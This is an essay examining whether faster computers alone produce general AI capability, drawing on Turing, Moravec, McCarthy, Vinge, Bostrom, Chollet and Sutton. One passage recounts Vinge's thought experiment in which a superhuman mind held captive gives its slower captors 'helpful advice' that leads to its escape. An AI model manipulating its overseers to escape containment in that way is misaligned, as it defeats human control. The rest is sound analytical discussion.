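# Does computing power alone yield general capability? The narrow-tool argument and the replies to it

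## What the argument says, and the difference between a machine and its program

In its everyday form, the narrow-tool argument is that a computer a million times faster than today's that runs only a spreadsheet is just a very fast spreadsheet. It can recalculate a budget almost instantly, but it still cannot translate a letter or drive a car. People raise the argument against forecasts that AI will match human abilities by a certain year because computing power will have reached a certain level by then. If they are right, growth in computing speed is poor evidence of what machines will be able to do.

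The argument has no agreed author, but similar arguments have been published. The closest may be Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (2021), which accepts that speed can make a computer better at a task such as chess if the program's starting point is well matched to the result people want. But it credits that match to the programmer's skill and knowledge, and argues that the speed adds no humanlike intelligence. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* gives the simplest version of the argument, that supercomputers run a billion times faster than humans and are not intelligent.

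### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. What a computer does with its input depends on the program it is running.
2. A faster machine carries out the steps of that program sooner. It does not change the program.
3. A program for one application does only the work of that application.
4. Therefore a faster machine that runs one application can still do only what that application does.

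The weak conclusion is that speed is not sufficient for general capability. The spreadsheet example establishes this, since a single case of great speed without breadth refutes the claim that speed always brings breadth.

People often go further and draw the strong conclusion that machines will not come to do everything. This does not follow, because the premises concern a machine whose program stays the same and leave open which programs people will write for faster machines. To reach the strong conclusion, one must also assume that no single program can be general, whatever machine runs it, and that no collection of narrow programs adds up to general capability. One probably also has to assume that faster machines do not help people find better programs. Any of these assumptions might be true, but the spreadsheet example is not evidence for them.

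Mind Matters' *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* (2021) argues that no amount of speed will make a computer more powerful than a Turing machine (a simple abstract model of a computer), because all computation is physical and a Turing machine can model all physical phenomena. How much of a limit that is depends on what a Turing machine can do, and on whether a computer's limits lie in the machine or in its program.

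### Machine and program

The machine is the physical equipment, the circuits and the memory. A program is a list of instructions for the machine to carry out, and an application is a program for a particular job, such as a spreadsheet or a flight simulator. The everyday version of the argument moves from "this computer runs only a spreadsheet" to "this computer is a spreadsheet", a step that is easy to miss. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the same laptop can also run a flight simulator.

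The mathematician Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, worked out why that is possible before anyone had built an electronic computer. He imagined a machine with a paper tape running through it. The tape consists of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. A table of rules covers each combination of state and scanned symbol: what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, on alternate squares, and needs only four rules:

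| State | Scanned square | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | nothing | right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | 1 | right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | nothing | right | 1 |

This machine is about as narrow as a machine can be. Running it a billion times faster would only produce the same zeros and ones a billion times sooner, so the narrow-tool argument is correct about it.

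Turing then turned the table into text. State 1 becomes DA, state 2 becomes DAA, and so on. A blank becomes D, the symbol 0 becomes DC and the symbol 1 becomes DCC. R stands for a move to the right. The first row of the table becomes DADDCRDAA, which means that in state 1 (DA), scanning a blank (D), the machine writes 0 (DC), moves right (R) and goes to state 2 (DAA). Four such strings with semicolons between them describe the whole machine, and this description can be written on a tape.

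So he designed a second machine, the universal machine, whose tape begins with the rules of some other machine written out in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* divides the tape into two regions. One holds the rules of the machine under imitation. The other holds a running record of that machine: what is on its tape, which square it is scanning and what state it is in. The universal machine then goes round a loop:

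1. Find the latest entry in the record and mark the state and the scanned symbol.
2. Go through the rules, comparing each with the marked pair, until one matches.
3. Mark what the matching rule prescribes: the symbol to write, the move and the next state.
4. Copy out a new entry in the record with those changes made, erase the marks and start again.

At each step in the loop, the machine finds, compares, copies or erases letters. The universal machine's own table of rules never changes, but the machine does a different job when the text at the start of the tape is different. Turing showed that this one design can compute any sequence that any machine of his kind can compute. Most computer scientists also accept the Church-Turing thesis that machines of this kind can solve every problem that a step-by-step procedure can solve, which would make one sort of hardware enough for all computation.

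This makes the ceiling in the second Mind Matters article very high. Some problems do lie above it. Turing proved, for instance, that no machine can determine, for every other machine, whether it will ever print a 0. But if a Turing machine can model all physical phenomena, as the article maintains, then anyone who thinks the human brain is physical must accept that people are under the same ceiling. Using the ceiling as an argument against thinking machines requires the further claim that something in human intelligence is not physical, or not computable, and the speed of computers has no bearing on that claim.

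Universality describes what hardware could compute, and the program determines what it actually computes. A universal machine loaded with the four rules above prints zeros and ones, just as the narrow machine did. The theory also assumes an endless tape and endless time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. A real machine is therefore universal only within the limits of its memory, and its raw computing power (how many operations it can perform, whatever program it runs) determines which programs finish soon enough to be useful. The narrow-tool argument is consistent with this role for speed, because it holds the program fixed.

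A program can treat other programs as data, just as Turing's machine treats other machines, so even a spreadsheet, the stock example of a narrow tool, can be universal in the same sense as the computer it runs on. Microsoft's Excel now lets users define functions that call themselves, which means its formulas can in principle express any computation. General capability evidently requires more than this, since a person still has to come up with the formulas.

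### From rewiring to stored programs

The distinction between a machine and its program was still mostly theoretical for the first electronic machines. British codebreakers in the Second World War had machines for particular jobs. The bombes ran through possible settings of the German Enigma cipher machine, and Colossus, in service from 1944, attacked a different cipher that the German high command used for teleprinter messages. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, could take on many kinds of numerical problem. But to change its program, operators had to in effect rebuild part of the machine by plugging in cables and turning switches, which could take days.

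The stored-program computer did away with the rewiring. It keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so changing the job means loading different numbers. This is an electronic version of Turing's idea of writing the rules on the tape. A small experimental computer at the University of Manchester, called the Baby, ran the first such program in June 1948. The program had 17 instructions and looked for the largest proper factor of 2 to the power of 18. It took 52 minutes and about 3.5 million operations, or a little over a thousand a second. Cambridge's EDSAC followed in 1949 and gave researchers a regular computing service.

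In *Power and Presence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of a machine specialised for the task. But when the task changes, people can reprogram the general machine instead of replacing it, as they would have to do with a specialised one. Special-purpose hardware, whose circuits perform one kind of computation and cannot be reprogrammed for others, therefore makes sense where the task is enormous and never changes.

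### Vast power, one function

Bitcoin mining is such a task. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose transactions are recorded in a shared ledger, and the network pays whoever adds the next block of entries. To add a block, a miner has to find a version of the block's header whose hash falls below a target. A hash is a fixed-length number that a formula produces from a piece of data; Bitcoin applies a formula called SHA-256 twice. Nobody can predict the output, so the miner must use trial and error, as *What Is Hash Rate?* explains, changing one field in the header, hashing it again and checking the result.

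The Bitcoin network was making between 1,000 and 1,100 exahashes per second in late November 2026, according to a Turkish news report from that month, *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede*. That is roughly 10²¹ guesses per second, even after the 8% fall over the year that Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miners Hammered Again as Price Rout Squeezes Margins* describes. The figure is an estimate because miners do not report their speed. At difficulty D, a block takes about D × 2³² hashes on average, and the network sets D so that blocks should arrive every 600 seconds. A German market report, *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), gives D as 134.82 trillion from 14 November, which implies about 965 exahashes per second. This is a little below the range in the Turkish report, as expected if blocks were arriving slightly ahead of schedule.

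Nearly all of this work happens on chips made for mining. CoinTurk's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* (2026) notes that they do it far more efficiently than general-purpose chips. The steps of SHA-256 are built into the hashing circuits, which have no program that could be replaced. They cannot add up a column of prices, sort a list of names, run a language model or even mine a currency that uses a different hash formula. Their guesses also don't count towards FLOP, the usual measure of computing for AI, because a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part and hashing involves none. The Manchester Baby, at a thousand operations a second, could in principle have done any of these jobs, given enough memory and time.

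The behaviour of mining companies fits this picture. Several large ones have been moving into AI, and according to the Turkish report, they reuse their electricity contracts, cooling and buildings, but not their chips. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) cites an estimate by BlocksBridge Consulting that the shift has displaced about $1.5 billion worth of mining hardware, some of which smaller miners may be buying to continue mining elsewhere. If those chips could train AI models, their owners would be unlikely to sell them during an AI boom.

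So it matters whether a figure for computing power counts special-purpose or general-purpose hardware. One system can contain both: Moravec rated the special-purpose chips in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as equal to 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and its general-purpose part at only 1,000 MIPS. In programmable machines, which include the chips that train today's AI models, any limit of the kind the narrow-tool argument describes comes from the software, not the hardware.

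### What would count as general

General capability here means performing competently on a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody specifically built the system for. A narrow system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, and people have to rebuild or retrain it before it can do others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the examples of a self-driving car, which cannot offer a valid move when someone holds a chessboard in front of its camera, and the best chess program, which cannot find its way to city hall.

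Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence similarly, as the extent to which a system can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. Generality therefore comes in degrees. Even a very simple goal-seeking system succeeds in some environments, and no finite system succeeds at every goal in all of them. People, for example, cannot sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Generality also varies along a great many dimensions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to weigh, say, verbal puzzles against vision or grasping with five fingers to arrive at a single score. These points rule out a sharp threshold between narrow and general systems but still allow rough comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel readily agree that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure.

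The strong conclusion should therefore be reworded to say that machines will not come to do most of what people can do, including unfamiliar tasks. The literal claim that "machines will not come to do everything" is not worth disputing, because it is true of anything finite, including people.

The narrow-tool position is that a machine's abilities come from its programs and that more speed does not widen the range of those abilities. The computing-power position is that enough computing power makes general methods workable, so that a single program can be general. Moravec opens his chapter by claiming that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". The joined-components position is that general capability comes from combining many components that each do one limited job. *Intelligence is not Artificial* likens the rationale for building one program per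 task, but not the method, to that of Marvin Minsky's 1985 book *The Society of Mind*, which described a general intelligence as a society of specialised agents.

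## The case that speed does not widen what a program can do

The narrow-tool position is strongest when the program stays the same and only the machine gets faster. A faster machine gives the same answer sooner, and even programs that can use the extra time often gain surprisingly little from it.

### The same answer, sooner

Suppose a program takes an input, works through its steps and stops with an answer. A machine k times faster runs each step in 1/k of the time, but the steps and their order are the same, so the answer is the same. A tax calculation that took an hour takes 3.6 seconds on a machine a thousand times faster, but it gives the same figure, even if a mistake in the program makes that figure wrong.

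A Mind Matters article on smartness and speed gives the example of two computers that look for the x in x + 2 = 5 by trial and error. One is the world's fastest supercomputer, but its program tries only negative numbers, so it never finds the answer, however fast it runs. The other is a pocket calculator whose program counts up from 0 and finds 3 on its fourth attempt. If the supercomputer ran the calculator's program, it would find the answer much sooner than the calculator does.

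This step needs a qualification, because an answer that comes too late is often useless. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that Intel's 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow for live speech recognition but would manage it if sped up. The extra speed lets the machine do something it could not do before, but someone still has to load a speech-recognition program, because running a spreadsheet faster does not enable the machine to take dictation.

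### What extra time buys in a search

Some programs have no fixed stopping point. A chess program searches, trying out possible sequences of moves and comparing where they lead, and it looks as far ahead as the clock allows. A faster machine can therefore change which move the program chooses as well as how soon it moves. Speed does improve the answers a search gives, and the question is by how much.

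Let b be the effective branching factor, the average number of continuations the program examines at each position after discarding those it need not pursue. Looking one level ahead (one move by one side) means examining b positions, two levels means b², and d levels means about b^d. A machine that can examine N positions in the time allowed therefore reaches the depth d at which

b^d = N, so d = log N / log b.

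A machine k times faster examines kN positions in the same time. Its depth is

(log N + log k) / log b = d + log k / log b.

A k-fold speed-up adds log k / log b levels, however fast the machine was to begin with. With b = 6 and k = 1000, that is 3 / 0.778, or about 3.9 levels. A further thousandfold speed-up adds another 3.9. To keep adding levels at a steady rate, engineers would have to keep multiplying the speed.

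A better program can search much deeper on the same machine. At a billion positions per move, a program with an effective branching factor (b) of 6 searches 11.6 levels ahead. If a programmer cuts b to 3, the same machine searches 18.9 levels ahead. The old program would need a machine nearly 480,000 times faster to reach that depth.

The return on speed is not always this poor. It depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Sorting is cheap, for example, because the work grows only a little faster than the length of the list. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam on computational chemistry, where even the fastest and least accurate methods need work that grows with the square of the problem's size. The arithmetic for a thousandfold speed-up comes out like this:

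| Task | How the work grows | What the speed-up buys |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list of a million items | n log n | A list about 680 times longer |
| The fastest methods in computational chemistry | n² | A problem about 32 times larger |
| Looking ahead in a game with b = 6 | 6^d | About 3.9 more levels |

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described a general law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. He offered it as an explanation that analysts in 2050 might give if human-level machines had never arrived. He said he was not claiming it was true, and he called his wording a bungle because he had no measure of how effective software is.

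He also said he would bet on the Counterpoint if people kept building the largest systems by deterministic software engineering, and against it if they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods. By that test, the Counterpoint has arguably done badly, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by brain cells and trained on examples rather than written line by line.

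*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more generally that people read too much into steep growth in difficulty. The theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and an approximate answer is often good enough. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, and the work needed for an exact answer can grow explosively as cities are added. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Small advantages can also have large consequences, particularly when they compound. Searching deeper in a game matters only because it helps a player win, and a player who sees four levels further than an otherwise equal opponent may win most of the games.

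These are good reasons not to infer from a logarithmic return that speed hardly matters. They weaken the narrow-tool position itself less, because every gain in the table lets a program do more of the same task. A faster sorting program can sort a longer list, but no speed-up turns it into a program that plays chess.

### A dog that thinks faster

Several writers have made the argument with a dog instead of a spreadsheet. In *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge (1993) imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in some deeper way, which he admitted was hard to describe precisely.

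Vinge brought up the dog while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. So he thought speed would make a human-like mind formidable. A dog gains much less because it does not have that kind of thought to speed up. Vinge added that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different, and rewiring the mind amounts to changing the program.

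The psychologist Steven Pinker was blunter in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." The AI researcher Walsh (2016) quotes this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* to support his "fast thinking dog" argument, that a dog which thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Pinker's remark is true, but it is more a warning than an argument. The rest of the passage is about domed cities, jet-packs and other imagined futures that never came.

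Walsh argues that human intelligence depends on many things besides quick thinking, including years of experience and training, and he sees no clear way to replace those by raising a machine's clock speed. He also grants that faster computers have helped AI a good deal by letting systems learn more quickly and from more data.

Vinge and Walsh both accepted the weak conclusion, that speed is not enough, but not the strong one, and neither was a sceptic about machine intelligence. Walsh argues against the idea that machines will improve themselves at a runaway pace, but in the same paper he predicts superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because of the trend in hardware. He thought the software would take many false starts, and so would probably arrive only after machines had become substantially more powerful than brains.

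Yampolskiy replies that the dog argument is an untested intuition. People have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic. A dog's brain is a neural network much like a human one, and some people who are missing most of their brain have near-normal abilities, which he takes as a sign that brain structures are quite general. Given thousands of years of training, he thinks, a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess. The evidence from damaged brains is thin, since those brains are still human. But the reply does point to a weakness in the example, which is that a dog's "program", unlike the spreadsheet's, changes as it learns. Whether a dog could learn chess in a thousand years depends on how far its way of learning can take it, which speed alone does not determine.

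*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives two other answers to Walsh. An artificial mind might form more powerful mental representations than people have, or engineers might copy a human brain into a computer and run it fast. Either might well produce something superhuman. But both start with a better program than the dog's brain in Walsh's example, so neither shows that speed alone widens what a program can do.

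### Twenty poodles

In *Genius dogs*, a message sent to a mailing list on 5 October 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether speeding up a human brain enough would make it a superintelligence, and whether it would do the same for a dog's.

Bostrom argued that anyone of normal intelligence can act as a universal machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience, by following written rules one at a time. If the Church-Turing thesis is right and brains work mechanically, then whatever a brain does is computable, and so is whatever a superintelligence would do. It follows that an ordinary person, sped up enough and following the right rules, could be a superintelligence. Bostrom guessed that the rules might even be short enough to memorise. They could describe the general layout of a neural network and a fairly simple learning rule.

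Then he gave a "recipe" for doing the same with twenty poodles:

1. Teach the dogs the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights give the input, and the dog responds by pushing with a paw. He allowed a few months for this.
2. Copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer, stimulate their virtual optic nerves to provide the input and read the output from their motor nerves.
3. Write the instructions on the virtual tape, so that the dogs need not remember them and can simply run back and forth carrying them out.
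4. Take the majority's response as the output at each step, because a bored dog makes mistakes but all twenty are unlikely to get bored at the same moment. Any dog that disagrees with the majority gets a virtual electric shock.
5. Use the resulting machine to run the universal intelligence algorithm, or to simulate the brain of a human genius.

The programmer Hal Finney replied within the hour. In his answer, Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, objected that the recipe takes a superintelligent program for granted. Anyone who had such a program could run it much more efficiently on an ordinary computer, without the poodles. What interested him was how difficult it would be to create the program. (John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar point to Moravec.)

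Finney's second objection was that the intelligence would not belong to the dogs. He borrowed this from the debate over the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle's opponents say that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system, not the man. Likewise, the simulated genius would be a new entity, and the poodles would be no smarter than before. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes a similar case, in which an ant has billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant might come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would end up in the notebooks, and someone would have had to set the ant up to use them well.

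Finney thought Bostrom had skipped the question of whether a person would become a superintelligence if a wish made them think a million times faster and changed nothing else. He doubted that time alone could turn ordinary ability into genius. In an earlier debate, in June 1996, he had argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought about it. He had also proposed testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from Mensa, the high-IQ society, though he noted that cheating might be hard to prevent.

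I agree with Finney on Bostrom's original question, but the two were partly discussing different things. The dog's mind is the program in Vinge's example, whereas Bostrom's recipe uses dogs as the hardware, and a dog's limits are very weak evidence about the limits of a program that runs on dogs. The recipe is an odd but sound demonstration that universality lets slow, simple parts carry out any computation, though Finney is right that it does not help produce the program.

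### One function, or the ability to learn new ones

Piero Scaruffi's *Intelligence is not Artificial* describes a robot he saw presented at Stanford in 2013. It could take the elevator and buy a cup of coffee upstairs, which required recognising a glass door as a door, finding the call button, placing an order and staying out of people's way. The trip took 40 minutes. Scaruffi wanted to know when a robot would do the errand in five minutes, as people do, and in all circumstances, including those the engineer had not programmed it for.

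If computation were all that held a coffee-fetching robot back, a machine eight times faster would let it fetch coffee quickly enough but would bring it no closer to doing other tasks. Scaruffi argues that a robot that can only fetch coffee may be just another appliance, because nobody would call a person intelligent if their brain could do only one thing. He attributes much of the apparent progress in AI to miniaturisation, which made it possible to connect thousands of cheap processors. He contrasts the resulting one-function programs with people, who apply a skill from one task to another without being told to.

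François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made that contrast precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill, or how well a system does a task, from intelligence, or how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks. People often confuse the two because humans who have one usually have the other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its engineers had done the learning. They had worked out how to build a chess machine, and Chollet notes that neither the machine nor what they had learned carried over to anything but similar board games.

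His formal version has two parts. An "intelligent system" learns from a series of training situations and produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it can do on one task at that moment. The skill program then takes the test alone. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the system's intelligence, and Chollet averages this over all the tasks under consideration. The terms rest on the length of the shortest program S that reaches the required skill:

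- Priors are the share of S that the system contained before training. If S takes 1,000 bits to write down and someone who already had the untrained system would need only 300 more, the priors are 0.7.
- Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives in training, as a share of the length of S.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that is still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training situations. It is zero if memorising the lessons is enough to pass the test.

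If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and one has priors plus experience of 0.2 while the other has 0.8, the first scores four times as high. The formula does not include running time, so a system with the same experience on a machine a thousand times faster gets the same intelligence score. Chollet mentions that computing, time and energy efficiency could be added, but he thought efficiency in using information was the more useful target for research.

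This is close to a mathematical version of the narrow-tool argument, although the result comes from the choice of definition, and Chollet says other definitions may be valid. More substantially, he argues that with unlimited training data, even a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one could master any video game without getting better at anything else. He cites OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

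In 2019 he judged that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) had produced only this local kind of competence, though he allowed that later methods derived from it might generalise better. He proposed to test this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles meant to require very little prior knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles and not general intelligence. The objection is fair, but it applies to the test, and the distinction between skill and learning may still hold.

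Chollet has criticised the industry's reliance on large language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats an older remark of his that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence by "five to 10 years". His latest reported comment is more optimistic about computing in general. In September 2026, The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* reported that he had returned to his 2021 prediction that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science, and now found it "looking obvious by the day". That prediction is about the tools scientists will use, and very skilful tools could spread through every science without being efficient learners in his sense. The comment is therefore consistent with his distinction between skill and efficient learning.

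In Chollet's scheme, running an intelligent system faster can help it with new tasks, because it can try more candidate skill programs before a deadline, although its intelligence score stays the same. Running one of those skill programs faster does not make it more skilful or help with new tasks.

### The halting problem

Mind Matters also makes a stronger argument, which would rule out human-level machines at any speed. It rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. No program can do this in every case.

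Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether any given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P, uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "never stops". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. Therefore, no program can do what H was supposed to do.

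Speed plays no part in the proof, so the article is right that faster machines will not help. It then lists tasks that it says depend on the halting problem, including understanding human language, driving without human help and producing new scientific theories. It argues that computers can manage narrow cases of these tasks, but that a general solution always runs into the halting problem, and that human-level intelligence would need general solutions.

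The theorem rules out only a general method, meaning one that is correct for every program and every input. Driving as well as a person does not require such a method. Human drivers misjudge some situations, human scientists have many theories they cannot settle, and no one has shown that people can solve the halting problem. Yampolskiy says a system need not solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, because there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Walsh agrees that no gain in performance will make an undecidable problem decidable, but still predicts superhuman AI.

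Scaruffi also cites Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. He concludes that there is a proven limit to what machines can "understand". The theorem does prove a limit, but again it is a limit on answering such questions correctly for every program.

Undecidability is also no evidence that a program must be narrow, and the argument gets the relation between the two more or less backwards. The limit applies to every computer, including the universal machine, which is as flexible as a computer can be. The halting problem is easy for a sufficiently narrow machine. For example, anyone can see that Turing's four-rule machine, which prints zeros and ones, never stops. The problem becomes unsolvable when machines are flexible enough to run arbitrary programs.

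### How broad can one application be?

The case is sound for a program that stays fixed. More speed lets it finish sooner or search deeper, but doesn't widen the range of tasks the programmer gave it. I don't see a good reply to this weak conclusion.

The strong conclusion holds only if the one application is narrow, and the argument doesn't prove that it must be. A spreadsheet is narrow because of what its designers put into it. The premise that a program does only the work of its one application would still be true if that application were "learn whatever task the user sets". Bostrom guessed that the rules for such a learner might fit in a person's memory. If he was right, speed would not widen that program either, because it would be broad from the start. Speed would determine how long the program took to learn a new task, which could be anywhere from an afternoon to a thousand years.

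## The case that enough computing power makes general methods work

A general learner that needs a thousand years for each new task is useless. People who stress computing power think this problem explains much of AI's history. In their view, researchers often had a workable general method, or could have found one by experiment, but their machines were too slow to run it.

Moravec made an early and very confident version of this case in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He was working on computer vision at Stanford with a PDP-10, a typical machine in the big AI laboratories of the time, and had come to think it was hopelessly underpowered.

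### A shortfall of a million

Moravec first estimated how much computing human vision does:

1. About a million separate fibres run through the optic nerve, so he treated each view as an image of a million pixels.
2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He took this to mean that the brain applies a thousand operations to each image.
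3. The eye handles about ten images a second.

That makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million pixels. With carefully hand-written code, a PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to perform one such operation on an image of 256 × 256 pixels, so a million pixels would take at least 160 seconds. Performing 10,000 of these operations every second would therefore take at least 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec reasoned that a computer, being more flexible than nerve tissue, need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he divided the figure by ten and rounded down to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

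The inference from the cortex's thickness to a thousand operations has the least evidence. Biologists had studied the layers near the retina in some detail, but Moravec assumed that the rest of the visual system computes as intensively as those layers.

To compare a computer with a whole brain, he needed a measure that did not depend on the task. A stationary rock does little computing, he reasoned, because it is so predictable. So he measured how unpredictably a system changes state. If a system can go next to any of N states, with probability pᵢ of going to state i and an expected time tᵢ for that change, its compute power is

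Σ −pᵢ log₂(pᵢ) / tᵢ bits per second.

When all N states are equally likely and each change takes time t, compute power is log₂(N) / t. A fully predictable machine has no compute power, because its next state has probability 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

Moravec estimated that the brain has "about a million" times the computing power of a PDP-10, measuring both in bits per second. Every microsecond, the PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ fast storage slots and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which gives 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec called this an extreme upper bound, because the same instructions in a different order often have the same outcome, and he corrected it to 8.5 million. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second.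 That is 1.5 million times the computer's upper bound and 4.7 million times the corrected figure.

The match with the vision estimate is weaker support than it seems. The brain figure assumes that every neuron can switch independently of all the others. The measure also does not distinguish useful computing from noise, so forty billion electronic coin-flippers, each flipping once a millisecond, would score as high as a human brain.

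The measure is still relevant to the narrow-tool argument. Turing's four-rule machine is fully predictable, so it scores zero, even if it runs a billion times faster. For other machines, an n-fold speed-up multiplies compute power by n. But Moravec also defined "compute energy", which leaves out time, so speed doesn't affect it. Over the long run, it measures the total variety of states a system could ever reach. Without external devices, the PDP-10's compute energy was the size of its memory, 9.4 million bits.

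Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a revision of the essay that he finished in 1978, includes a chart on this scale that places the PDP-10 between a slug and a bee. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy computing power equal to a human brain's by about 1986. The prediction failed, and in 1998 he forecast that this would happen in the 2020s.

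### With enough power, a shingle will fly

Moravec compared AI with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Likewise, octopuses, birds, whales and primates had evolved large brains separately, which suggested to him that intelligence might not be so hard to build. He wrote that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly.

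An engine pushes whatever it is attached to, but a processor does nothing useful without a program. The analogy therefore needs a further premise, which Moravec supplied: "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems". In his view, researchers worked on cleverer methods that needed less computation only because their machines could not run the brute force ones. If he was right, the programs already existed and only computing power was missing.

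He also made a more modest claim, that faster computers would let AI researchers compare impractical schemes by trying them, and that the results would suggest better ones. He compared this to aircraft design, where designers refined their theory of lift and turbulence best after they had some bad aeroplanes to experiment with. The claim conflicts with the strong form of the narrow-tool argument, which has to assume that faster machines do not help people find better programs.

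John McCarthy had written a reply by 29 May, 17 days after the date on Moravec's essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the AI ideas of the time were sure to produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought the program was the harder part, and that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase".

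He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and used Moravec's numbers to show how to test it. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each is 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in just under two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew how to solve vision by brute force, he could run the program on a single picture and show people the result.

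This is probably the best argument in the exchange, because a slow machine only delays a working program's answer. Moravec repeated the brute-force claim word for word in the 1978 revision but did not demonstrate it.

His point about experiments still holds despite the objection. Nobody gets a vision program right on the first attempt. Testing a thousand versions on one picture each would take five years on the PDP-10, but under three minutes on a machine a million times faster.

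### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. He thinks researchers go wrong by treating the available computing as fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge of the task would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially, so far more of it becomes available soon after a typical research project would end. Methods that can use the extra computing then overtake programs built around human knowledge, which do well at first but level off.

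Sutton gives four main cases. In chess, a program using deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

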